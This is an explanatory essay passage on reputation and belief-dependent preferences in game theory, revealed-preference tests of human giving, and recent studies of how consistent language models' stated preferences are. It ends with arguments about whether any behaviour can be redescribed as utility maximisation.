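Existing theory already covers a player who values a good reputation only for the payoffs it brings. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. If both play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move, each earns 3 a round. If one of them switches to defecting every round, that player earns 4 once and then 2 a round.

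The argument seems to fail when both players know which round is the last. Players who care only about their own payoffs defect in that round whatever happened earlier. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round.

In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the other player's type can restore cooperation. Suppose the chess player and a colleague play three rounds with the payoffs above. He is selfish, but she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he plays tit for tat.

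1. In the first round both cooperate. Since a tit-for-tat player would also have cooperated, she learns nothing about him.
2. In the second round she cooperates again. This is worth 5.4 to her over the last two rounds, against 5.2 for defecting, because a tit-for-tat player would reward her in the third round. He defects and gets 4.
3. In the last round both defect.

He earns 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If he had defected at once, he would have earned only 8, because he would have got 4 in the first round, given himself away, and got 2 in each of the remaining rounds. So he cooperates at first to protect a reputation he doesn't deserve. She also gains by cooperating in the first round, since her plan is worth 8.4 and the best alternative is worth 8.2.

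In longer games, a much smaller doubt is enough. Kreps and his colleagues proved that, for any given doubt, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that does not grow with the game's length. The players therefore cooperate most of the time in a long enough game. The selfish colleague's utility is still only his own payoff, and his reputation is the probability she assigns to his being a tit-for-tat player.

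Crandall and Goodrich built a learning program on a similar idea. It picks the most profitable action from those it classes as socially responsible. In a version of the dilemma played on a grid, two copies of the program settled on cooperation after 84 rounds on average, while two programs that only looked for the most profitable reply settled on defection.

### When beliefs are part of the payoff

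Other players value being well regarded for its own sake, and would give something up for it even in the last round. Their utility depends directly on what others believe. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games to represent such players. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, explain that in an equilibrium of such a game, everyone's beliefs match what the players actually do, and no player can gain by changing strategy while those beliefs stay fixed.

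*Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) adapts an example from the 1989 paper. Bob can act boldly or timidly, and he cares what Ann thinks of him. If she expects him to be bold with probability q, his utility is 2 − q if he acts boldly and 3(1 − q) if he acts timidly.

| Ann's expectation | Bold | Timid | Bob's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly timid (q = 0) | 2 | 3 | timid |
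| Even chance (q = ½) | 1.5 | 1.5 | either |
| Certainly bold (q = 1) | 1 | 0 | bold |

Each row is an equilibrium, because Bob is willing to do what Ann expects. He prefers the first row, where he gets 3, to the last, where he gets 1. But if Ann already expects him to be bold, acting timidly gives him 0.

These payoffs are not linear in the probabilities of what Bob does. Suppose he acts boldly with probability q and Ann expects exactly that. His expected utility is then

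q(2 − q) + (1 − q) × 3(1 − q) = 2q² − 4q + 3

This equals 3 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1. An even chance of the bold and timid acts is worth 1.5. It would be worth the average, 2, if the acts were complete outcomes, but changing the probability also changes what Ann expects. Once we include her expectation in the outcome, Bob maximizes expected utility again. With q fixed, his utility for any gamble between the two acts is the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

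Giving a player like Bob different payoffs for the two acts can't always produce the same behavior. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) quotes an example from Geanakoplos and his coauthors that shows this. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she wants to surprise him, so she sends whichever gift he doesn't expect. In the only equilibrium, she sends each gift with a probability of one half. If her payoffs were fixed, always sending the better gift would be an equilibrium, as would always sending either one if they were equally good.

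Beliefs about beliefs can matter too. In another example from the 1989 paper, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through, a woman submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two reviewers. One always rejects it, and the other prefers to accept it if he thinks she is confident enough. Her confidence makes acceptance better but rejection much worse. In one equilibrium, she expects rejection, gets it, and has a utility of 0. In another, the second reviewer always accepts, so her proposal has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, but her average utility is −1 because rejection hurts so much.

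A finite psychological game has an equilibrium if utility varies continuously with beliefs, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove for a broad class of such games. The equilibrium may involve probabilities, as in the flowers example. Battigalli and Dufwenberg interpret these probabilities as other people's uncertainty about what a player will do, so the woman in the example needn't toss a coin.

Their 2009 paper also lets beliefs change during play, which the original theory did not. Suppose Ann can split $2 evenly with Bob or trust him with the money. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them $2, or grab $4 and leave her nothing. Grabbing makes him feel guilty in proportion to how strongly he thinks she expected him to share. If β is the probability he thinks she gave to his sharing, grabbing is worth 4 − 5β to him. Ann has reason to trust him only if she thinks he is at least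 50 percent likely to share. So when she trusts him, he can infer that she thinks this, which makes β at least ½. Grabbing is then worth at most 1.5 to him, less than the 2 he gets from sharing, so he shares.

### Looking honest

A player's behavior can also depend on what an audience learns afterwards, even if the audience can do nothing about it. In a model by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), which Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey describes, a man rolls a die in private and reports the result. He receives the reported number in dollars, except that a six counts as zero. He doesn't mind cheating, but he loses θ for each dollar by which the audience thinks he overstated his roll.

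Suppose θ is 3. If the audience expected everyone to be honest, he would lie and report a five, since nobody would suspect him. If it expected everyone to report a five, it would assume an average overstatement of $2.50. A five would then be worth 5 − 3 × 2.5 = −2.5, and he would do better to report a zero, which nobody can suspect. So in equilibrium some people lie, but not everyone reports a five. If the audience could see the die, he would always tell the truth, whereas in an ordinary game, showing a bystander the die after the last move would make no difference.

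### When no equilibrium exists

In these examples, a slightly stronger expectation changes utility only slightly. People often think in coarser terms, such as "he's sure I'll let him down". *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines utility over descriptions of the situation in a chosen language, so players can care about a difference only if the language can express it.

One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Alice and Bob are selfish, but neither wants to confirm the other's low expectations. If Bob is sure that Alice will defect, defecting is worth −1 to her, whatever he does. Otherwise she gets the usual payoffs, and the same rule applies to Bob.

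This game has no equilibrium, even if the players can randomize. Suppose Alice cooperates with some probability above zero. In equilibrium Bob knows this, so he isn't sure that she will defect. The usual payoffs then apply, and she should always defect. But if she always defects, he is sure of it, and she should cooperate, which gives her at least 0 instead of −1.

The trouble comes from the jump at complete certainty. Suppose instead that Alice's indignation grows with the probability q that Bob assigns to her defecting, so that defecting gives her a weighted average of −1 and her usual payoff, with weight q on the −1. If Bob feels the same way, there is an equilibrium in which each defects about 36 percent of the time, and cooperating and defecting are both worth about 1.92.

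Rationalizability is a weaker standard than equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. In the game of low expectations, both strategies are rationalizable. Alice can cooperate because she thinks Bob is sure she will defect, or defect because she thinks he is sure she will cooperate. Her beliefs about Bob need not be correct.

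Sometimes no choice meets even this standard. Suppose Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if she doesn't suspect it, doesn't suspect that he thinks she suspects, and so on without end. If she has no suspicion at any level, she is sure he won't propose. But she believes he is rational, and he would wait only if he thought she might suspect, so she must suspect at some level after all. Her suspicion requires a possible situation in which a rational Bob proposes. He would propose only if he thought she might suspect nothing, which we have just ruled out. So neither proposing nor waiting is rationalizable.

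Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that this can't happen if each player's utility depends on a finite number of statements, so Bob would have a rationalizable choice if he worried about only the first ten levels of suspicion. They also suggest that the missing equilibria may be a fault of the equilibrium concept, which requires everyone to foresee everyone's strategy. I agree, at least for players who want to surprise each other, because no one can surprise a player whose beliefs are correct.

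### Why a payment can reduce generosity

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006) apply the idea of reputation as an end to generous acts. A person may do a good deed because she values it, because it pays, or because it makes her look good. A simple version, close to one in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, is

U = money − cost + v + r × (others' estimate of v)

where v is how much she values the deed itself and r how much she cares about seeming generous. Others can't see v, so they have to infer it from what she does. A payment adds to the first term, but it can lower the last, because people who don't care about the deed may now do it for the money.

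Suppose the organizers of a charity event invite 100 chess players to give up a day for an exhibition. Giving up the day lowers each player's utility by 9. The value of v is 2 for the 70 generous players and 0 for the 30 who care mainly about money, and r is 4 for all of them. Spectators form an opinion only of the players who appear.

Suppose there is no fee and spectators believe that everyone who appears is generous. Appearing is then worth 2 + 4 × 2 − 9 = 1 to a generous player and 8 − 9 = −1 to the others. So only the 70 generous players appear, and the spectators' belief is correct.

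Now the organizers offer a fee, worth 1 to the generous players and 10 to the others. The 30 others appear for the money, whatever anyone thinks of them. If all 100 came, spectators would estimate v at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Appearing would then be worth 1 + 2 + 4 × 1.4 − 9 = −0.4 to a generous player, so she stays at home. Once the generous players drop out, appearing no longer looks generous at all, which gives them even less reason to come, and the fee ends up cutting the number of players from 70 to 30.

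A large enough fee reverses the effect. Once it is worth more than 7 to the generous players, they come even if everyone thinks they are doing it for the money. If nobody could see who took part, a fee could only raise the number who come, because there would be no good impression for it to spoil.

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), the economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested whether payment reduces generosity. They gave three groups of people in Sweden the chance to become blood donors. They offered the first group no payment, the second 50 kronor (about $7), and the third 50 kronor that they could keep or give to charity. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent agreed when offered payment, and 53 percent agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men's responses did not differ significantly between the groups.

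The recovery in the third group fits the signaling model, because a woman who gives the money away shows that she didn't come for it. But the women might have disliked taking money for a gift even if nobody knew. Comparing the same offers in public and in private would be a better test. Even that might not separate the two explanations, because in Bénabou and Tirole's model the audience can be the person's own later self, who remembers what she did but not why.

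### The second-largest slice

A player who cares about how a choice looks can also choose differently depending on the options refused. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice if the large one is gone.

The guest's choices violate a basic consistency condition. If someone chooses an option from a set, he should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that choices fit a single ranking of the options exactly when they meet this condition. (They call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it isn't Arrow's condition of that name.) The guest also violates a second condition, that an option chosen over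 each of the others in pairs should be chosen when all are available. He chooses the small slice over either of the others when offered only two, but not when offered all three.

His choices are consistent again if he also cares about not seeming greedy. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to him, and taking the largest one available lowers his utility by 2.5 because it seems greedy.

| Slices on offer | Small | Medium | Large | Choice |
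|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | medium |
| Small and medium | 1 | −0.5 | – | small |
| Small and large | 1 | – | 0.5 | small |
| Medium and large | – | 2 | 0.5 | medium |

"The medium slice, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice, the largest there was" are now different outcomes, and one utility function explains every choice. (Whether a theory that allows such redescriptions can still be wrong about anyone is a separate question.)

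An observer who knew only which slices the guest took might not find this explanation. Kalai and colleagues study an observer who instead looks for the fewest rankings that explain the choices, applying different rankings to different menus. With 100 slices he would need seven rankings, and none of them would include the guest's concern about greed.

### Frog's legs on the menu

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner offered chicken or steak chooses chicken. When frog's legs are also on the menu, he chooses steak. He violates the same condition as the guest, because he takes steak from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

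The diner may not care about the options he refuses. Frog's legs on the menu suggest a good kitchen, and he wants steak only if it's cooked well. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 10 to him, a badly cooked one 0, and chicken 6 in any restaurant. If he thinks the kitchen is 50 percent likely to be good, steak is worth 5 and he orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that probability to 90 percent, steak is worth 9 and he orders it. His beliefs about the kitchen have changed, but his utilities for the meals haven't. He hasn't violated the consistency condition, because it applies to choices made with the same information.

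We can tell the two explanations apart by giving the information separately. If the diner already knew how good the cook was, seeing frog's legs on the menu would make no difference to his choice. The guest knows how big each slice is and still avoids the largest, but he might take it if nobody could see what he had left. People who order the second-cheapest wine could be like either the diner or the guest, since they may suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable or may not want to look stingy.

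Experiments with money have found similar effects. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment by John List in which the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5. When dictators could give between $0 and $5, about 70 percent gave something, and gifts clustered at $2.50. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, that cluster disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20 percent took the dollar.

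Adding the option to take the other player's money led many dictators to give nothing, even though most dictators refused that option. No utility function over the two players' money explains this. A concern about seeming selfish could explain it, because giving nothing is the meanest choice when taking isn't allowed, but when taking is allowed, it means declining to take the other person's money.

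Capraro and colleagues also report that some dictators pay $1 to avoid the game altogether. A wish not to disappoint the recipient could explain this. Suppose a dictator has $10, the recipient expects $3, and for each dollar the gift falls short, the dictator feels guilt as bad as losing 50 cents. Keeping everything is then worth $8.50 and giving $3 is worth $7. If leaving means the recipient never expects anything, leaving is worth $9, so the dictator pays to leave.

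## Do people and AI models with mixed motives choose consistently?

So far we have started from a player's utilities and worked out what she would choose. Experimenters instead observe choices and ask whether any utility function could have produced them. Economists had to guess at the wrestlers' motives from the sumo results, but experimenters can set the price of each option and see how people respond.

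### Two budgets that cross

Suppose the chess player twice divides 60 tokens between herself and a stranger. The first time, a token is worth 2 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to the stranger if she gives it away. The second time, it is worth 1 point kept and 2 points given. Points are worth money, and she makes these choices:

| Budget | Tokens kept | Tokens given | Her points | Stranger's points |
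|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

On the first budget, she chose 20 points for herself and 50 for the stranger. Taking 50 for herself and giving the stranger 20 would have cost only 45 tokens, leaving 15 to give both of them more, so she seems to prefer the division she chose. But on the second budget, she took 50 and gave the stranger 20, even though the division she chose the first time would also have cost only 45 tokens. No utility function that rises with both people's points fits both choices.

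The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out certain contradictions between a person's choices. If she chooses A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. A chain of such choices can link options that she never compared directly. Under GARP, if a chain leads from A to B, she never chooses B when A would have cost less than her whole budget.

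*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) states a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A finite set of choices from budgets with fixed prices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices maximize some utility function in which every outcome can be improved on. Without that last condition, a function that gave every outcome the same number would fit any choices. If such a function exists, there is also one that is continuous, rises with each good, and values a mixture of two outcomes at no less than the average of their values.

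If choices fail the consistency test, no well-behaved utility function fits them, whatever its formula. Passing shows only that at least one such function fits, and usually many do.

Most people occasionally choose inconsistently, so economists also measure how serious a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index is the fraction to which all the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The player's index is 0.75 because each option she turned down would have cost 45 of her 60 tokens.

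### How students give money away

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave this kind of task to 176 students from economics courses. Students in four sessions each faced eight budgets, and those in a fifth session faced eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one of each student's choices with an anonymous partner.

The students gave away more when their partner gained more from each point they gave up. On average, they gave away 20 percent of their tokens when the partner gained 1 point for every 3 they gave up, and 32 percent when the partner gained 3 points for every 1.

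Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the axioms tested, and for 14 of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Three students had serious violations, with an efficiency index below 0.95.

This result would mean little if the test were easy to pass, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who picked a random point on every budget.

| Test | Students with a violation | Random choosers with a violation |
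|---|---|---|
| Eight budgets | 13 of 142 (9%) | 78% |
| Eleven budgets | 5 of 34 (15%) | 95% |

The researchers also simulated students by drawing each choice from the answers real students had given on that budget. Of these simulated students, 76 percent violated the axioms on the shorter test and 86 percent on the longer one. The real students' consistency therefore came from each person following their own pattern rather than a shared one.

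Three patterns were common. In the last column, Andreoni and Miller assign everyone else to the pattern closest to their choices.

| Type | What the student maximizes | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | her own money | 40 students | 47% |
| Equalizing | the smaller of the two amounts | 25 students | 30% |
| Total-maximizing | the sum of the two amounts | 11 students | 22% |

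On the chess player's two budgets, a selfish student keeps every token both times. An equalizing student makes sure each person gets 40 points both times. A total-maximizing student keeps everything on the first budget and gives everything away on the second, which is consistent even though it may look erratic.

### Paying to hold someone else back

All of this assumes that people never mind a stranger getting more. To test this, Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 students in the fifth session a fixed division of points and let them choose what each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If the student had 10 points and the partner had 130, the highest value paid the student $1 and the partner $13. A student who disliked the gap could shrink it by choosing a lower value, but this also reduced her own payment.

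Eight of the 34, or 23 percent, chose less than the full value at least once, mostly when they were behind. Four of the eight still made choices that fitted a utility function of a fairly standard shape, except that it could fall as the partner's money rose, while the other four made choices that did not fit such a function.

These answers don't fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula for people who dislike being behind. If each point is worth v dollars, the formula gives the student a utility of 10v − a × 120v, or v × (10 − 120a). So she should choose the full 10 cents if a is below 1/12 and zero if a is above it. Only one student ever chose zero, and most of those who lowered the value stopped partway.

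In the formula, *a* must also be above 1/3 to explain why someone rejects 20 percent of the money in an ultimatum game, yet 27 of the 34 students left the $1 and $13 division at full value. The two experiments used different people, but the results probably differ because someone who rejects a low offer is responding to the person who made it, while here the experimenters had set the division and the partner had done nothing wrong.

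### Consistent, but for what reason?

A student can pass the test with more than one motive. Someone who equalizes the payments may care about fairness, feel guilty about keeping more, or want the experimenters to think well of her. She will pass with any mixture of these motives that leads to the same choices.

Someone who passes the consistency test may still behave differently elsewhere. When each dollar given up provided the other person with one dollar, students gave away about 23 percent of the money, much as in earlier experiments. But Andreoni and Miller mention two studies with stricter anonymity, in which average gifts were only 9 and 15 percent. This suggests that some of the giving depends on who can see it.

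They used the three types to predict behavior in other games, with some success. They predicted that 6 to 22 percent of choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners would be cooperative, and 20 percent were. In games where people contribute to a common fund, the predictions fitted the first round fairly well, but by the last round people gave less than predicted. They conclude that a theory of giving may need to include the setting as well as the final amounts of money.

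### More budgets and more goods

Eight budgets give people few chances to contradict themselves. Fisman and colleagues had 76 Berkeley students make 50 choices each by pointing at a graph on a computer. Only eight students never contradicted themselves, and all eight kept everything every time.

The students look more consistent on the efficiency index, which was above 0.90 for 71 percent of them and above 0.95 for 54 percent. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP. Their index averaged 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. On eight random budgets, however, random choosers averaged 0.91. A high score on a short test is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the researchers carefully choose budgets that cross, as Andreoni and Miller did.

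With 50 choices from each person, Fisman and colleagues could also estimate a separate utility function for each student:

U = [a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the student's own payment, o is the other person's, and a is the weight on her own. If ρ is 1, U is a weighted sum of the payments. The further ρ falls below zero, the more U depends on the smaller payment. They left out students who were nearly always selfish or too inconsistent, and estimated the function for 45 people. Of these, 24 leaned toward raising the total, 16 leaned toward reducing the difference, and five were in between.

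People choose much less consistently among ordinary goods. According to Andreoni and Miller, Reinhard Sippel's 1997 experiments offered eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, on ten budgets, and 95 percent of the subjects violated GARP. In a similar study with 20 budgets, Aurelio Mattei found violations in 30 to 50 percent of subjects. A violation can be trivial, so these percentages don't show how inconsistent people were. But eight goods are harder to weigh against each other than two sums of money, and an agent with many goals faces choices more like those of Sippel's subjects.

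### Is first place worth anything without a prize?

The giving experiments leave out the chess player's first motive, winning. To measure it separately, researchers asked more than 3,000 people to imagine contests with no prizes and an anonymous leaderboard. In most of these contests, six people competed to take the most steps in a month or solve the most puzzles in ten minutes. The researchers used the same method that gave the chess player's Draw a utility of 0.75, this time with gambles between first and last place.

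In the largest study, with 1,960 people, 79 percent gave answers implying that they would rather toss a coin between first and third place than take second. Most were cautious near the bottom, where 72 percent would rather take fifth place than toss a coin between fourth and last. For 68 percent, moving from second to first was worth more than moving from last to fifth.

People can therefore give meaningful answers about rank when there is no money to win, which supports treating rank as a separate attribute. But the method assigns first place a utility of 1 and last place a utility of 0 for everyone, including people who barely care where they finish, so it can't show how much prize money anyone would give up for a title. The contests were also imaginary.

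The answers also varied more than the percentages show. For 28 percent of people, utility did not rise steadily from fifth place to second, and only 26 percent showed all the patterns the researchers had predicted.

First place may also matter less to people when nobody has earned it. In a 2014 experiment, the economist Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave people random sums of money and told them how they ranked. People in last place gambled more often than others to improve their rank, but those near the top showed no special desire to be first.

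### One utility function for a language model

Researchers have also tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can answer thousands of questions about what they would choose. Here, "preferences" means only that a model's answers look as if they came from a ranking.

Some early tests used budgets like those above. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes one from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks involving risk, time, giving and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people achieve in similar experiments, though each task offered only two goods and relatively few budgets. In another study, telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP much more often.

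Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a far broader set of choices in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question repeatedly, with the two outcomes in both orders, because the same model can give different answers.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for this variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability that the model picks x over y is

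P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap equal to the square root in the formula gives 84 percent.

The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its answers. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal.

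Answers to open questions matched the fitted utilities less well. For example, when asked which painting to save from a fire, with no list of options, the largest models named the one with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 percent of the time.

### Order, wording and a neutral answer

Some of the models' answers depended on the order of the options. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked whichever came first. It consistently picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference, and they count such answers as 50–50.

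That is plausible, but the same answers could come from a preferential gap, especially if raising the sum to $3,100 didn't change them. A forced choice between A and B therefore can't establish that the preferences are complete.

Other changes in presentation also affect models' answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little across languages, phrasings and labels. They averaged many choices over both orders, which would partly cancel out the effects that Khan and colleagues measured directly.

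The two teams disagree most about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from its forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison between countries on a rating scale. The model again favored some countries when the scale had no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" every time when that answer was available.

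Khan and colleagues conclude that the earlier result came largely from the way the question was asked. But GPT-4o still favored some countries after they averaged its ratings over both orders, which an indifferent model should not do. So the forced choices show a real pattern, though it disappears when the model can decline to choose. Neither format by itself shows how the model would act if lives depended on its decision.

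### New measurements in 2026

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Every model avoided investments that were worse in both respects. The models' transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and four models scored 1.

The models did worse when a third investment was added that was clearly inferior to one of the first two. If a model picks A three times as often as B, it should still do so after the third option is added. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The extra investment carried no information about the others, unlike the frog's legs on the diner's menu. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not. This instability affects the model's choices mainly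 when two options are close.

To put a price on something, an assistant has to judge how strong a preference is. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $50 for one chair and $30 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgments of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can summarize them faithfully.

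In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found inconsistencies even in simple choices. They had seven models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma, a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

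Researchers tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain inconsistent choices. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every model failed this test on nearly every task, even with the wording and order held fixed.

This test is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which lets utility vary more for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A's utility averages 2 but varies widely, while B's and C's stay close to 1 and 0. The model then picks B over C almost always, but A over C only somewhat more than half the time, so it fails the test even though it has a single utility function. A cycle like the one in the moral dilemma is stronger evidence against a single utility function, because under the formula a model always picks the outcome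 with the higher average more than half the time, which rules out cycles.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's combined answers form cycles because the model switches between several rankings, each consistent on its own. May's students also made cyclical choices when they counted attributes. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did. Some models needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings, but one was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except the jokes.

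A model can have several rankings without having several motives. Four models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where there is a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, put Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This inconsistency reflects confusion about facts, and some of the cycles in moral questions may have a similar cause. All seven models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles are rarer in larger models.

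### Do the preferences carry over to other tasks?

Perfectly consistent answers to a questionnaire might not predict choices in other settings. One test is to fit the same utility function to very different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up such a comparison between the preferences that models reveal in ten kinds of choice task, including budget tasks like Andreoni and Miller's, and those they reveal in strategic games.

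In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied how well models work. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each one would fund.

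The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to do their best improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could recognize the improvement.

The promised funding had some effect on the models, though they may not have treated it as real. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no such promise. Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore good evidence that a ranking can predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how well it will work to bring them about.

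## If any motive can be added, does the utility function still say anything?

The guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake looked inconsistent until we counted his wish not to seem greedy. But if a theorist may add a motive whenever someone looks inconsistent, no behavior can count against the claim that a person maximizes utility, and we can't use that claim to predict what she will do.

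The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any behavior. Let a history, h, be everything that has happened so far. List the action that the agent would take after every possible history, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action listed for h, and 0 otherwise.

If a utility function gives 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and 0 to anything else, the agent maximizes its total utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies this recipe to a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function gives 1 to the exact twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. The creature might instead care about the whole history of the universe and happen to like the one that contains these twitches, or it might be indifferent to everything.

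The recipe proves that some utility function fits any given pattern of behavior, but different patterns may need different functions. If we claim that a player's utility is her prize money, she can disprove it by taking the smaller of two certain prizes. But no choice she makes can disprove the claim that she maximizes some utility function if we don't specify the function or what it depends on.

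### How to repair a cycle

Suppose the chess player chooses Aarhus over Bergen, Bergen over Cork, and Cork over Aarhus. No utility function over the three tournaments fits these choices, but we can split Aarhus into two outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Aarhus, after turning down Bergen | 3 |
| Bergen | 2 |
| Cork | 1 |
| Aarhus, after turning down Cork | 0 |

She now always takes the option with the higher utility. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that this works for any cycle of three options. For longer menus, we can treat each option on each menu as a separate outcome and give a utility of 1 to the one she picks and 0 to the rest.

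Redescription also excuses an agent from money pumps. Mr. S. paid $75 to end up in the job he started with, but he may have wanted a career with three job changes. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler has paid twice to end up back at the starting point, yet nobody thinks this is irrational.

Shah notes that his recipe assumes an agent whose actions all have certain results, while most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries. But we can redescribe the prizes of a lottery too. In Allais's case, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then prefer holding 33 of 100 tickets that pay $2,500 to holding 34 that pay $2,400. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $2,400 has a utility of 100 and winning $2,500 has a utility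 of 104. The 33 tickets are then worth 34.32 and the 34 tickets 34, which fits the second choice. But the first gamble is worth 0.33 × 104 + 0.66 × 100 = 100.32, so an agent with these utilities should have taken it over the certain $2,400, which is worth 100.

Suppose it hurts more to win nothing after turning down a certain $2,400, so that outcome has a utility of −50. The gamble's expected utility falls to 99.82, and both choices maximize expected utility. This regret may well be real, but a theorist could have added it to the utility function whether or not anyone felt it.

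### Which outcomes may we tell apart?

John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who only wants a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting one outcome in two makes both men's preferences consistent, even though only Maurice seems sensible.

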